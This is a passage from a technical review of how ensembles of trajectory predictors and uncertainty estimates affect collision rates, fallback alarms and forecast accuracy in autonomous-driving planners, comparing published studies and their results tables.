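A planner that used a single predictor and ignored uncertainty collided in 20.6 percent of scenarios. Accounting for short-term uncertainty lowered this to 15.4 percent, and adding long-term uncertainty lowered it to 12.5 percent. The best version that accounted for all three kinds of uncertainty collided in 7.8 percent. Nearly all the failures were collisions, so the planner did not lower its collision rate by standing still.

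The ensemble helped only when combined with the other kinds of uncertainty. Five predictors that each forecast a single path, without a distribution around it, did no better than one predictor that included short-term uncertainty.

The choice between average and maximum risk mattered less, and neither won consistently.

| Version of the planner | Collisions, average risk | Collisions, maximum risk |
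|---|---|---|
| Short-term uncertainty and ensemble, collision check on the members' averaged path | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Same, collision check on each member's path | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Same, with members trained on shuffled data instead of resamples | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| All three kinds of uncertainty | 7.8% | 8.3% |

The largest gap in the table is four scenarios out of 384 and the others are two, so chance could easily explain them. Shao and colleagues conclude that planning for the worst case improves safety without losing efficiency, but their best version uses the average. That version already scores each ensemble member by its most dangerous manoeuvre, so it averages worst cases. This left little to gain from also taking the maximum over the members.

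The method of checking for collisions made a larger difference than the choice between average and maximum risk. Under the maximum-risk rule, checking each ensemble member's predicted path separately, instead of one averaged path, prevented 12 collisions, probably because the averaged path can be one that no member predicts.

Training on resampled data also helped in this study, lowering the ensemble's average displacement error from 0.705 to 0.665 and preventing six collisions under the maximum-risk rule. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, by contrast, found that resampling hurts an ensemble. Shao and colleagues accept that it weakens each member, but argue that it makes the members more varied, which helps in unfamiliar scenes.

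Unlike the Tsinghua left-turn planners, this planner did not slow down as the ensemble grew. With two members it averaged 5.69 m/s and collided in 14.1 percent of scenarios, and with ten it averaged 5.78 m/s and collided in 11.5 percent. Between those sizes the collision rate fluctuated, at 12.0 percent with four members, 10.7 with five, 12.5 with six and 10.9 with nine. Shao and colleagues choose five as the best balance. Five gave the lowest collision rate of the nine sizes tested, but because the rates fluctuated, the best number might be different in another set of scenarios.

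The planner's design may explain why its speed held up. The planner removes a candidate only when the share of members that forecast a collision exceeds a threshold, and one member's share shrinks as the ensemble grows. The maximum over members affects only the risk cost, which is finite. The planner can also accelerate out of danger. In one T-junction example, with vehicles close in front and behind, a planner with a single predictor crashed and one with an ensemble did not.

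The clearest evidence for the ensemble comes from tests where Shao and colleagues hid some road users behind obstacles and added noise to the measured motion of the others. These conditions differ from the training data, so epistemic uncertainty should matter more.

| Uncertainty in the planner | Collisions, normal test | Collisions, hidden road users and heavy noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 22.7% |
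| Short-term | 15.4% | 19.5% |
| Short-term and long-term | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| Short-term and ensemble | 10.7% | 12.8% |
| All three | 7.8% | 13.3% |

Modelling the different manoeuvres without the ensemble lost much of its benefit when the measurements became unreliable. The simpler planner with the ensemble had only about eight more collisions in the harder test than in the normal one.

### Disagreement as an alarm

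A planner can also use disagreement among the predictors to trigger a fallback instead of to choose a path. When disagreement passes a threshold, the car brakes, switches to a simpler planner or asks a human to take over.

Filos and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could warn of a crash early enough to be useful. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and measured the uncertainty four seconds before impact, an interval they based on research into drivers' reaction times. A car travelling at 14 metres per second covers 56 metres in that time. They found that disagreement between the models in RIP's ensemble was a useful warning, but the single model's score for its path was not.

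Testing an alarm only on crashes measures how often it would have sounded in time, but not how often it would sound unnecessarily. A car that asked its driver to take over at every second junction would be of little use.

Filos and colleagues also built adaptive robust imitative planning (AdaRIP), a version of RIP that learns from its handovers. When the alarm sounds, the car follows an expert's path instead of its own, and the system stores the expert's choice as a new example and updates the models. In the experiments, CARLA's autopilot stood in for the human expert.

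On the tasks where RIP had done worst, AdaRIP's success rate rose with the number of expert demonstrations. For a planner that only reacts to uncertainty, the same roundabout stays unfamiliar however often the car meets it, and AdaRIP therefore addresses this weakness. Filos and colleagues acknowledge but do not solve two problems with the method. It needs many demonstrations, and a network that learns a new situation can forget old ones, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

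### Learned drivers that give way when uncertain

Much of the research on alarms uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulator that rewards progress and penalises collisions. The program's network estimates the value of each action, which is the total reward expected if the car takes that action now. An ensemble gives several estimates of each value, and their spread measures epistemic uncertainty.

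Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained ten networks to drive a 16-metre truck on a one-way, three-lane motorway. To make the networks disagree in unfamiliar situations, they gave each one a randomised prior function, a second network with random weights that never change. A member's estimate is

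*Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) = *f*ₖ(*s*, *a*) + *β* × *p*ₖ(*s*, *a*)

where *s* is the situation, *a* the action, *f*ₖ the trained network, *p*ₖ the fixed one and *β* a number that sets its influence. In familiar situations, training adjusts *f*ₖ until the sum matches the rewards, which cancels the random part. In unfamiliar situations nothing cancels it, and the ten sums scatter. This reduces the risk that members agree merely because they share a design and training data.

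The truck takes the action with the highest average value among those whose estimates agree well enough. Hoel and colleagues measure disagreement as the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. In normal traffic this ratio settled at about 0.01, so they set the limit at 0.02. If no action is within the limit, the truck stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s².

The truck then faced situations that its training had not included. Every scene with an oncoming vehicle gave a ratio above 0.2, ten times the limit. In another test, the truck approached a stationary vehicle in its lane at 25 m/s. Braking gently at 1 m/s² would take 312 metres, more than the 200-metre range of its sensors, whereas braking at 4 m/s² takes 78 metres. A driver with one network braked too late and crashed. The ensemble's ratio exceeded the limit as soon as the stationary vehicle came into range, and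 the truck stopped in time.

In a third situation, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the next lane. Changing lanes still had the best average estimate across the ensemble, but the individual estimates for that action varied too much. The estimates for braking gently behind the slow vehicle ahead were close enough together, so the truck did that and changed lanes after the fast car had passed. These demonstrations each cover a single situation and do not give a collision rate.

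*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) uses ten networks for a car that crosses one or two streams of traffic. With a limit of 0.2, the alarm prevented all collisions in 100 test drives, though with that number of drives the true collision rate could still be as high as 3 percent. When the other cars drove at up to 20 m/s, instead of the 8 to 12 m/s used in training, the alarm prevented most collisions and sounded more often as the speed rose.

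Part of that gain may come from stronger braking. The fallback could brake at up to 10 m/s² with no limit on jerk, while the learned driver could brake at only 5 m/s² with a jerk limit. With the same emergency braking, the learned driver might have avoided some of the crashes without an alarm.

### The number of networks and the two kinds of uncertainty

The third study, *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), varied the ensemble size. Hoel, Wolff and Laine simulated a truck that has to cross dense traffic at a junction where obstacles block part of the view. They trained each version five times and tested it on 1,000 drives. The ± figures are standard deviations over the five training runs.

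| Networks | Drives with a collision | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 ± 1.0% | 34.8 ± 1.6 s |
| 10 | 1.5 ± 0.3% | 38.0 ± 1.8 s |
| 30 | 1.9 ± 0.4% | 34.6 ± 1.4 s |

Going from three to ten networks halved the collisions, but going to thirty didn't reduce them further. The truck also didn't get steadily slower as networks were added. As in the Tongji study, the driver averages the networks' estimates, so adding networks doesn't in itself make it more cautious. These tests ran without an alarm, and Hoel and colleagues conclude that the number of networks has little effect on performance in familiar traffic.

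The full method also estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Each network learns the whole distribution of possible rewards for an action instead of only the mean. The spread of that distribution, averaged over the networks, measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the networks' means measures epistemic uncertainty. The truck uses a backup policy if either uncertainty exceeds its own limit.

| Limits on uncertainty | Drives with a collision | Time to cross |
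|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Aleatoric 2.0 | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| Aleatoric 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Aleatoric 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Aleatoric 1.5 and epistemic 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Using the aleatoric limit alone to remove the last collisions, which occurred in about 3 of every 1,000 drives, added 24 seconds to the crossing. Using an epistemic limit as well removed them and added less than 2 seconds. In this test, a small number of the remaining crashes seem to have come from decisions the networks had learned poorly, and the epistemic limit picked these out without making the truck wait at every uncertain gap.

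The simulations also tested the ensemble with cars crossing at up to 25 m/s, though none had exceeded 15 m/s in training. Without an alarm, collisions rose sharply with speed. A strict limit on epistemic uncertainty brought collisions close to zero, but in more drives the truck was still waiting when time ran out.

Hoel and colleagues point out that a truck that always stopped when uncertain could end up in the middle of the junction and cause more collisions. Their backup policy therefore stops the truck only if it can still halt before the junction. Otherwise the truck follows the learned decision, however uncertain it is.

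### Falling back on a rule-based planner

A fallback can also be a complete planner. In a 2023 design by Zhou and colleagues, the car follows a learned policy when enough of its ten networks rate the policy's choice above that of a conventional rule-based planner, and otherwise switches to that planner. They tested each version on 1,000 attempted left turns at a T-junction in the CARLA simulator, counting a stop of about five seconds as a failure.

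The combined system's success rate rose from 67.2 to 94.8 percent as the learned policy trained, and the system did at least as well as the rule-based planner at every stage. The learned policy on its own was worse than the rule-based planner until it had trained for about 120,000 steps, so using it alone before then would have been dangerous.

The starting figure of 67.2 percent also shows the weakness of the approach. At that stage the car must have relied almost entirely on the rule-based planner, which assumes that other cars keep a simple, predetermined motion. This fallback fails in about a third of attempts, and an alarm can make the car only as safe as the planner that takes over.

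Zhou and colleagues criticise systems that switch at preset thresholds, because the thresholds may suit only particular scenarios and can block a learned policy from choosing a better action. Their method partly answers this objection by comparing the learned policy with a rule-based planner instead of judging uncertainty in isolation, but engineers still set its thresholds by hand. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share of networks that must agree, the system used the rule-based planner more often and its results moved closer to that planner's.

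The difference in disagreement between familiar and unfamiliar situations can be small. In three examples, the variance between the networks was 0.005 in a situation that training had covered 431 times, 0.013 in one covered 38 times and 0.017 in one never covered. Variance rose as coverage fell, but the last two situations are hard to separate with a fixed threshold. Hoel and colleagues' tenfold gap for oncoming vehicles is much easier to use, though an oncoming vehicle on a one-way motorway is also much more unusual.

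### Ensembles of plans from one diffusion model

Recent work often uses "ensemble" for something else. Wintel and colleagues base their braking rule on 128 plans from one diffusion model, and they acknowledge that the spread of these plans therefore mixes both kinds of uncertainty. Each plan consists of eight positions a quarter of a second apart. The planner converts each plan to a desired speed, and the variance of the 128 speeds triggers the braking.

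To see what triggers such an alarm, Wintel and colleagues examined the 100 moments with the highest variance in a full run of the Longest6 benchmark. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users, often while changing lanes or crossing a junction. They found no visible cause for the other 17. There was a collision in 7 of the 100 moments, and the car did something unsafe in 9 more.

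The spread therefore marks difficult moments fairly well, but most of them passed without incident, and stopping at each one would mean about five unnecessary stops for every dangerous scene. The spread can also miss danger. Wintel and colleagues report that the model failed to predict some dangerous situations, possibly because its training data covered them one-sidedly, and in those cases all 128 plans can agree.

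The paper reports that the variance exceeded 0.4, one of the tested thresholds, in less than 0.001 percent of about 700,000 frames. That would be at most seven frames, too few to explain the measured changes in driving, so 0.001 is probably a fraction, meaning 0.1 percent.

Lowering the threshold makes the car brake more often but did not make it safer. On Longest6, collisions with vehicles fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre at a threshold of 0.4, but were 1.11 at 0.3. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Wintel and colleagues do not expect a hard-coded threshold to carry over to other settings.

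### A threshold or a worst-case choice

A threshold on the ensemble's disagreement responds equally to unusually good and unusually bad forecasts, whereas the worst-case rule responds only to the bad ones.

Suppose five members estimate the value of merging now at 10, 10, 10, 10 and 4, and all five estimate the value of staying in lane at 3. Under the worst-case rule, the car merges, because even the lowest estimate for merging is higher than the estimate for staying. The estimates for merging have a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 2.4, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.27. With Hoel and colleagues' intersection limit of 0.2, the car would stay in its lane, although every member rates staying lower than merging.

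With the worst-case rule, the car can often keep driving, because the planner looks for a path that is acceptable under every member's predictions. An alarm instead replaces the planner's choice with a standard response that may not suit the scene. Braking works well before a junction, but poorly in front of a fast vehicle or halfway across a lane. An alarm also needs a limit on disagreement, which has to be set from data, while the worst-case rule needs none. Hoel and colleagues set their limit just above the ratios they saw in familiar driving, but those ratios do not show how high the ratio will rise in a dangerous scene.

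When every path is bad, an alarm that asks for help if the predictors disagree works better than RIP. RIP always returns a path, and it failed in more than half of the drives on CARNOVEL's roundabouts, where asking for help would have given the car another option. AdaRIP combines the two approaches by choosing a path and then checking how much the predictors disagree about it.

None of these studies compares the worst-case rule and an alarm on the same ensemble with the same fallback. AdaRIP comes closest, but it also learns from the expert on the routes where it is tested, so its improvement may not come from handing over alone. Neither approach helps when all the ensemble members make the same mistake.

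### Uncertainty that changes the decision

An alarm based on total disagreement can also sound unnecessarily. For example, members may disagree about a car that no candidate path comes near, in which case the best plan is the same whichever member is right.

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that measures uncertainty by its effect on the plan. The uncertainty is about what the car's sensors detect, not disagreement between trajectory predictors, but the principle is the same. A small model in the car handles most driving. A larger vision-language model in the cloud, which takes images and text, can identify objects the small one does not recognise, but calling it takes time, so the system has to decide when a call is worthwhile.

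The system generates several plausible versions of the scene, which differ in what an object is or exactly where it is. It plans a path in each version and estimates how much the planning cost would fall if the true version were known. Chen and colleagues call this reduction the expected planning gain. The system calls the cloud only if the gain outweighs the cost and delay of the call and the reply is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

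The same calculation works for an ensemble. At the left turn in the earlier example, going costs 1 if the way is clear, waiting costs 4, and one member in five forecasts a crash. Without further information, the car waits, at a cost of 4. If it could first learn which member was right, it would go in four cases out of five and wait in the fifth, for an average cost of 1.6. The information is therefore worth 2.4, which may justify creeping forward for a better view or asking a remote operator. If the fifth member disagreed only about a car driving away from the junction, the information would be worth nothing. However, the calculation gives each member equal weight, which is no better justified here than in the average rule.

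Chen and colleagues tested their system in CARLA on a route of about 110 metres with seven stationary vehicles and four objects that the onboard model had not learned to recognise. Without the cloud, the car finished in 25.9 seconds on average. Calling the cloud every five seconds cut the average to 24.1 seconds and took four calls. Calling it only when the expected gain was high enough cut the average to 22.4 seconds and took two. They also report finishing times up to 26.2 percent shorter in scenarios with moving obstacles. The averages come from ten repetitions of one short route, so they show that the method can work but not how it would perform across a city.

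The method can weigh only the uncertainty it detects, so the car cannot calculate what it would gain by identifying an object it has not flagged. In tests on object types that were not used in training or in setting the threshold, the onboard model's recall was 0.61, so it missed about four in ten such objects.

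## Recorded driving data: whether disagreement shows where forecasts are wrong

The worst-case rule helps only if the members of an ensemble disagree where their forecasts are wrong, because it can respond only to uncertainty that appears as disagreement. Closed-loop tests can't check this directly, because the predictors, the rule and the planner all affect the outcome. Recordings allow a narrower test, because they show what each road user did next. Researchers can measure the error in each forecast and check whether the members disagreed more where the error was larger.

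### Forecasts in a new city

Malinin and colleagues built the driving part of Shifts to test whether disagreement among predictors shows where their forecasts are wrong. Yandex's test fleet recorded 600,000 scenes in six places, and the predictors were trained only on scenes from Moscow without rain or snow. The final test used more dry scenes from Moscow and scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, some with rain or snow.

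The two types of predictor were both adapted from RIP. One is a fairly simple network that imitates recorded drivers, and the other is a generative model whose forecasts appear to vary more. Each ensemble outputs up to five paths with a confidence for each, and the table shows the average displacement error weighted by those confidences.

| Predictor | Moscow, dry | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|
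| One imitation network | 1.10 m | 1.41 m |
| Five imitation networks | 1.03 m | 1.30 m |
| One generative model | 1.55 m | 1.88 m |
| Five generative models | 1.42 m | 1.75 m |

An ensemble of five imitation networks had an error about 8 percent lower than a single network's in the new cities and 7 percent lower in Moscow. But moving from Moscow to the new cities raised the ensemble's error almost as much as the single network's, by 26 percent compared with 27 percent.

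Malinin and colleagues then checked whether the uncertainty scores separated scenes in the new cities from scenes in Moscow. They used ROC-AUC (also written AUROC), which here is the probability that a random scene from the new cities has a higher uncertainty score than a random scene from Moscow. A value of 100 percent means perfect separation, and 50 percent is chance. All the results lay between 49 and 53 percent, and ensembles of five did no better than single models.

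The likely reason, according to Malinin and colleagues, is that aleatoric uncertainty is high in every city. A busy junction in Moscow is hard to forecast even for a predictor trained on thousands of recordings of it, so it gets a high score too. Many scenes in Tel Aviv may also look much like scenes in Moscow, and a low score is correct for those. But the errors were over a quarter larger in the new cities, so a good score should have been higher there at least slightly more often than chance.

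These ensembles averaged their members' outputs, so the test evaluated only the signal that the worst-case rule depends on, not the rule itself.

### Large errors and large disagreements

A planner also doesn't need to detect that a city is new. Malinin and colleagues point out that a predictor can do well in an unfamiliar place and badly in a familiar one, and prefer to ask whether uncertainty is high where error is high.

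One test of an uncertainty score, such as ensemble disagreement, supposes that a human corrects the most uncertain forecast, then the next most uncertain, until every forecast is right. The average error over the whole dataset falls with each correction, and it falls fastest if the score ranks the worst forecasts as most uncertain. The error-retention curve plots this average against the fraction of forecasts not yet corrected, and the area under it summarizes the result. Correcting forecasts in random order would give an expected area of half the initial average error.

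For the single imitation network, the area was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.58 for random order. For the ensemble of five networks, it was 0.26, compared with 0.54. Both scores were therefore much better than chance at detecting large errors, even though they couldn't detect a new city. Relative to random order, the single network's score was nearly as good as the ensemble's, so most of the ensemble's advantage came from its more accurate forecasts.

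Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, trained five copies of a predictor from different random starts and used the spread of their forecast positions as the measure of uncertainty. On recordings from a junction in Tianjin, this spread accurately reflected the forecast errors.

Part of that agreement may come from speed. Over three seconds, a 10% error in speed puts a forecast off by 4.2 metres for a car travelling at 14 metres per second, but by only 0.6 metres for one travelling at 2. The spread among members also grows with speed, so it would rank errors well even if it responded to nothing else. Shao and colleagues found that the target vehicle's motion had a relatively strong effect on both the error and the disagreement. A planner already has the other cars' speeds. It needs the ensemble to identify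 the rare driver who will do something odd at an ordinary speed, and a ranking over all the forecasts can look good even if the ensemble fails to do that.

The link was weaker on motorways. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, used drone recordings from six places on German motorways to compare each forecast's error with its predicted uncertainty. For a deep ensemble the correlation was 0.33, which means that a straight-line relationship with uncertainty accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in error. Most of the total uncertainty was aleatoric rather than disagreement among the members, so disagreement contributed only part of this modest link.

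How a predictor produces its output can also distort the signal. *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports promising results using ensemble uncertainty to detect failures of Trajectron++, a widely used predictor. The same approach needed changes for PGP, which samples many routes along the lanes and then groups them into a few clusters. A score calculated from the clustered paths partly measures the clustering. Pooling all members' raw outputs and clustering them once gave better forecasts and better failure detection than a single model.

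### Disagreement about the plan and disagreement about a collision

A forecast can also be badly wrong without affecting the ego vehicle. Xiong, Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether uncertainty could predict collisions in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). They used UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end planners that turn camera images into a planned path for the next three seconds, on the nuScenes recordings. A plan counted as a collision if it brought the car within one metre of another road user's recorded position. About 8 percent of the plans met this broad definition.

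For each planner, Xiong and colleagues trained five members from different random starts. They retrained only the later parts of the network and kept the perception part the same. UniAD's members therefore differed in their forecasts and their plans, while VAD's members differed only in their plans. They calculated four scores from the ensembles:

- The variance of the end points of the five plans, a general measure of disagreement.
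- The collision probability implied by each member's plan and forecasts, averaged over the members.
- The smallest gap between a member's plan and any path it forecasts for another road user. The score averages these gaps over the members and subtracts one standard deviation.
- The share of members whose own forecasts show a collision with their own plan.

The table gives the probability that a plan leading to a collision gets a higher risk score than one that does not. It also includes RiskMonitor, a small network that Xiong and colleagues trained to predict collisions.

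| Score | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the end points | 59.9% | 62.7% |
| Average collision probability | 75.4% | 70.9% |
| Smallest gap, less its spread | 78.0% | 74.8% |
| Share of members forecasting a collision | 81.5% | 70.0% |
| Collision check with a single planner | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| RiskMonitor, planner's internal data only | 82.4% | 85.1% |
| RiskMonitor, with distances to other road users | 90.3% | 90.7% |

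The variance of the end points was only a little better than chance. It can be high on an empty road, where five members may stop or turn at different points without any danger, and low in a narrow street, where all five may agree on a path that passes half a metre from a cyclist. Scores that compare the plans with other road users' forecast paths avoid this problem, as do planners that check each candidate for collisions.

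The share of members forecasting a collision comes closest to the worst-case rule. That rule would reject a plan as soon as one member forecast a collision, but here each member checks its own plan instead of a shared one. On UniAD this measure scored 3 points higher than a single planner with the same check, which is less than the margin of error on either figure. On VAD it scored slightly lower. VAD's members all use the same forecasts of other cars, so their five checks differ only because their plans do, and taking the worst case over those forecasts would give the same result as using any one of them.

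### A small network trained to predict collisions

RiskMonitor works differently from an ensemble. The planner stays fixed, and the monitor takes as input the numbers the planner uses internally to represent its plan and each nearby road user. It learns from recordings which combinations came with a collision. The better version also receives the distance between the plan and every forecast path at each half-second step. It then adds the highest risk for any single road user to its overall estimate, because hitting any one of them counts as a collision.

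Because the data contain few collisions, Xiong and colleagues train four copies of the small network on different subsets of the harmless cases and average their outputs. The copies are small, though, and the planner has to run only once, whereas the ensemble needs five planners.

With distances included, RiskMonitor beat all four ensemble scores on both planners by more than the margin of error. At a threshold that caught half the collisions, 47 percent of RiskMonitor's alarms on VAD were correct, compared with 21 percent of the ensemble vote's alarms. On UniAD the two were close, at 63 and 59 percent.

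The monitor does better partly because it learns from collisions, while the members of an ensemble learn only to forecast and plan, and their disagreement is a by-product of training. But the monitor also depends on its training data, and the test scenes were new recordings from the same dataset. In a kind of scene that its training data did not contain, it could be confidently wrong, as a predictor can. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that it may generalise less well to unfamiliar sequences, and they don't test it in another city.

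Neither approach can do much about objects that the planner misses. Depending on the planner, 11 to 21 percent of the collisions involved a road user it had not detected.

Even the better monitor raised many false alarms. With one false alarm every two minutes, it caught 34 to 54 percent of the collision episodes across four planners, and with one every thirty seconds, it caught 71 to 84 percent. A car in service would need a far lower rate, perhaps one an hour, but the test recordings contain only about 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure performance at that rate.

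Xiong and colleagues also let the monitor brake in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that turns recorded scenes into realistic camera images and adds a vehicle on a collision course. UniAD on its own crashed in 63.9 percent of the runs, compared with 33.3 percent when the simple collision check triggered a full stop and 23.7 percent when RiskMonitor did. RiskMonitor reduced the crash rate from 36.6 to 0.6 percent for stationary obstacles, but only from 85.2 to 55.6 percent for oncoming vehicles. All the scenarios were dangerous, so a system that always braked would also have looked good. The test didn't include an ensemble.

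### Whether ensembles forecast better

Apart from any warning its disagreement gives, an ensemble usually forecasts better than its members, because averaging cancels some of the errors from each training run. Shao and colleagues measured this at six junctions, one in Tianjin, one in Bulgaria and four in the United States. For each junction, they trained five copies of the predictor on some recordings and tested them on others. The table gives the average displacement error over three seconds. The dropout column shows results for a substitute that needs less computation than an ensemble. It switches off random parts of one network and repeats the forecast.

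| Junction | Best of five single models | Dropout | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin | 0.402 m | 0.477 m | 0.389 m |
| Bulgaria | 0.641 m | 0.651 m | 0.615 m |
| US, junction 1 | 0.803 m | 1.036 m | 0.745 m |
| US, junction 2 | 0.816 m | 1.147 m | 0.775 m |
| US, junction 3 | 0.857 m | 1.083 m | 0.811 m |
| US, junction 4 | 0.619 m | 0.709 m | 0.591 m |

The ensemble beat its best member every time, and its error was 4 to 9 percent lower than the members' average. Shao and colleagues also trained on data from each junction and tested on all the others. They report that forecasts got worse when the junction changed, and that the ensemble made them more robust.

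These gains are small compared with the errors that cause crashes. Reducing the average error from 0.86 to 0.81 metres does not help when a car that was forecast to go straight turns left. A study of ready-made predictors gives figures for these harder cases, which matter more.

### Combining predictors of different designs

Thuremella, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction*, combined three published predictors without retraining them. The predictors are AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), Wayformer (16.5 million) and MTR (60.1 million). The combined forecast is the average of each predictor's most likely path, weighted by its confidence. The table gives the displacement error on two collections of recordings, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. The columns for the hardest cases show the average error over the 1 percent of cases that each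 model forecast worst.

| Predictor | nuScenes, all | nuScenes, hardest 1% | Argoverse 2, all | Argoverse 2, hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 3.23 m | 15.49 m | 2.46 m | 14.60 m |
| Wayformer | 2.49 m | 13.47 m | 2.50 m | 15.10 m |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 13.03 m | 1.94 m | 13.20 m |
| All three | 2.25 m | 11.27 m | 1.87 m | 11.73 m |

On nuScenes, the combination was about 10 percent more accurate than the best single predictor overall and 14 percent more accurate in the hardest cases. On Argoverse 2, where MTR is much better than the other predictors, the gains were 4 percent overall and 11 percent in the hardest cases. AutoBot, the weakest predictor, also helped. It often ignores lane markings, which makes it less accurate on average but better at sharp or irregular turns.

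An error of more than 11 metres is still useless for planning. For the worst-case rule, it matters more whether at least one member was right, and Thuremella and colleagues provide some evidence on that. They listed the hardest tenth of cases for each of three predictors. Only 15 to 18 percent of the cases on each list appeared on all three, and about a third appeared on no other list. So more than four-fifths of each predictor's hardest cases were outside the hardest tenth for at least one of the other two.

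The comparison also shows that the three networks tend to fail in the same scenes, despite their quite different sizes and designs. If their failures were independent, only 1 percent of each list would appear on both the others and 81 percent would appear on neither. Failures probably overlap even more among copies of a single design, which the Tsinghua planners use. Thuremella and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which an ensemble of mixed designs varied more, and forecast better, than ensembles of one design.

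### How to merge several possible futures

Thuremella and colleagues identify two main ways their method fails. When predictors forecast two different manoeuvres, the average of their forecasts can be a path that none of them predicted. The other failure occurs when a single predictor is confident and wrong, which pulls the average towards its forecast.

Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. One treats all the members' paths, with their probabilities, as a single distribution and samples from it, which keeps the two manoeuvres separate. Another combines averaging with a majority vote. A third uses the best predictor when its confidence is high and averages otherwise. Thuremella and colleagues tested the third rule with a threshold of 0.75 on MTR's confidence, and it did slightly worse than their plain weighted average.

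They also compute a confidence for the combined forecast from the spread of the three paths. The confidence drops when the paths diverge, which can be a sign to the planner that the average lies between two manoeuvres. The worst-case rule avoids this problem because it never merges the forecasts.

Using several predictors increases computing time. Running the three predictors one after another took 101 milliseconds per scene on an Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre processor. That is slightly longer than a 100-millisecond planning cycle, although running them in parallel would take less time.

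### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

Because of this cost, researchers look for ways to get an ensemble's uncertainty estimate from a single network. The most common is dropout, which engineers normally use only in training, to keep the network from relying too much on any one part. If dropout stays on while the car is driving, the forecast varies from run to run, and this variation serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. This method requires training only one network, but that network still has to run several times.

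Shao and colleagues found that dropout forecast worse than all five single models at five of the six junctions, and that its uncertainty was less informative than the ensemble's. They switched off half of the affected connections, a high share, and a lower one might have harmed the forecasts less.

Chugh and Dorn's comparison is more favorable to dropout. Their predictor forecasts a car's acceleration and rate of turn and calculates its positions from these with a simple model of how cars move, so it produces only paths that a car could drive. It uses three seconds of observed motion to forecast the next five.

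| | Single network | Dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (ADE) | 0.56 m | 0.54 m | 0.44 m |
| Error after five seconds (FDE) | 1.76 m | 1.79 m | 1.49 m |
| Correlation of error and uncertainty | – | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Width of the 95% region | – | 2.61 m | 2.11 m |
| Actual coverage of that region | – | 95.7% | 95.4% |

The ensemble's forecasts were clearly more accurate, but dropout was equally good at indicating which forecasts were wrong. For the last two rows, Chugh and Dorn used conformal prediction with 685 calibration scenes and scaled the prediction regions separately for each time step of the forecast. Both methods' regions then covered almost exactly 95 percent of the test cases, and the ensemble's were 19 percent narrower than dropout's. A planner could therefore drive less cautiously with the ensemble at the same average coverage.

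The calibration scenes came from the same German motorways as the test scenes, so good coverage is unsurprising. Chugh and Dorn did not test the regions on other roads, and motorway traffic has few of the sudden changes of direction that make junctions hard to forecast.

With UniAD, dropout scored 64 percent as a predictor of collisions on nuScenes, about as poor as the ensemble's end-point variance. In the NeuroNCAP simulator it scored 50 percent, no better than chance. Xiong and colleagues applied dropout only to the part of the planner that produces the path, so it could not capture uncertainty about other road users.

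Other substitutes change the training. In distillation, one network learns to reproduce both the forecasts and the uncertainty of a whole ensemble, and only that network runs in the car. Malinin and colleagues describe such methods as a way to reduce the computation to that of a single model. Another approach has the members share most of their weights, which saves memory and time but makes the uncertainty estimates slightly worse, according to Shao and colleagues. Neither would fit the worst-case rule without changes, because a distilled network typically outputs an overall spread rather than the separate forecasts the rule needs, and members that share weights are more likely to make the same mistake.

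### Better forecast scores and better driving

Most of these studies evaluate forecasts, not driving. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested the connection between the two in closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, where other cars react to the ego vehicle. They ran the same planner with three predictors. Two of them, Trajectron++ and HAICU, are nearly the same network, but HAICU can also use the probability that a detected object is, for example, a cyclist and not a pedestrian. The third assumes that every car keeps its present speed and direction, and gives every forecast the same fixed uncertainty.

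The planner treats each forecast as a probability distribution. For every other car, it computes the region that contains the car with a chosen probability, enlarges that region by the size of both vehicles, and keeps the ego vehicle outside it. An unrealistically small spread in a forecast therefore puts the ego vehicle at risk of collision, while an unrealistically large one makes the regions big enough to block the road.

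The table gives results for eight-second forecasts. The displacement error is for the best of five sampled paths. The negative log-likelihood evaluates the whole predicted distribution and is high when the predictor gave little probability to what happened. Lower is better for both. The driving score runs from 0 to 1.

| Predictor | Error of the best path | Negative log-likelihood | Driving score |
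|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 4.71 m | 3.29 | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
| HAICU | 5.70 m | 1.95 | 0.79 ± 0.04 |
| Constant speed | 3.87 m | 1,720 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

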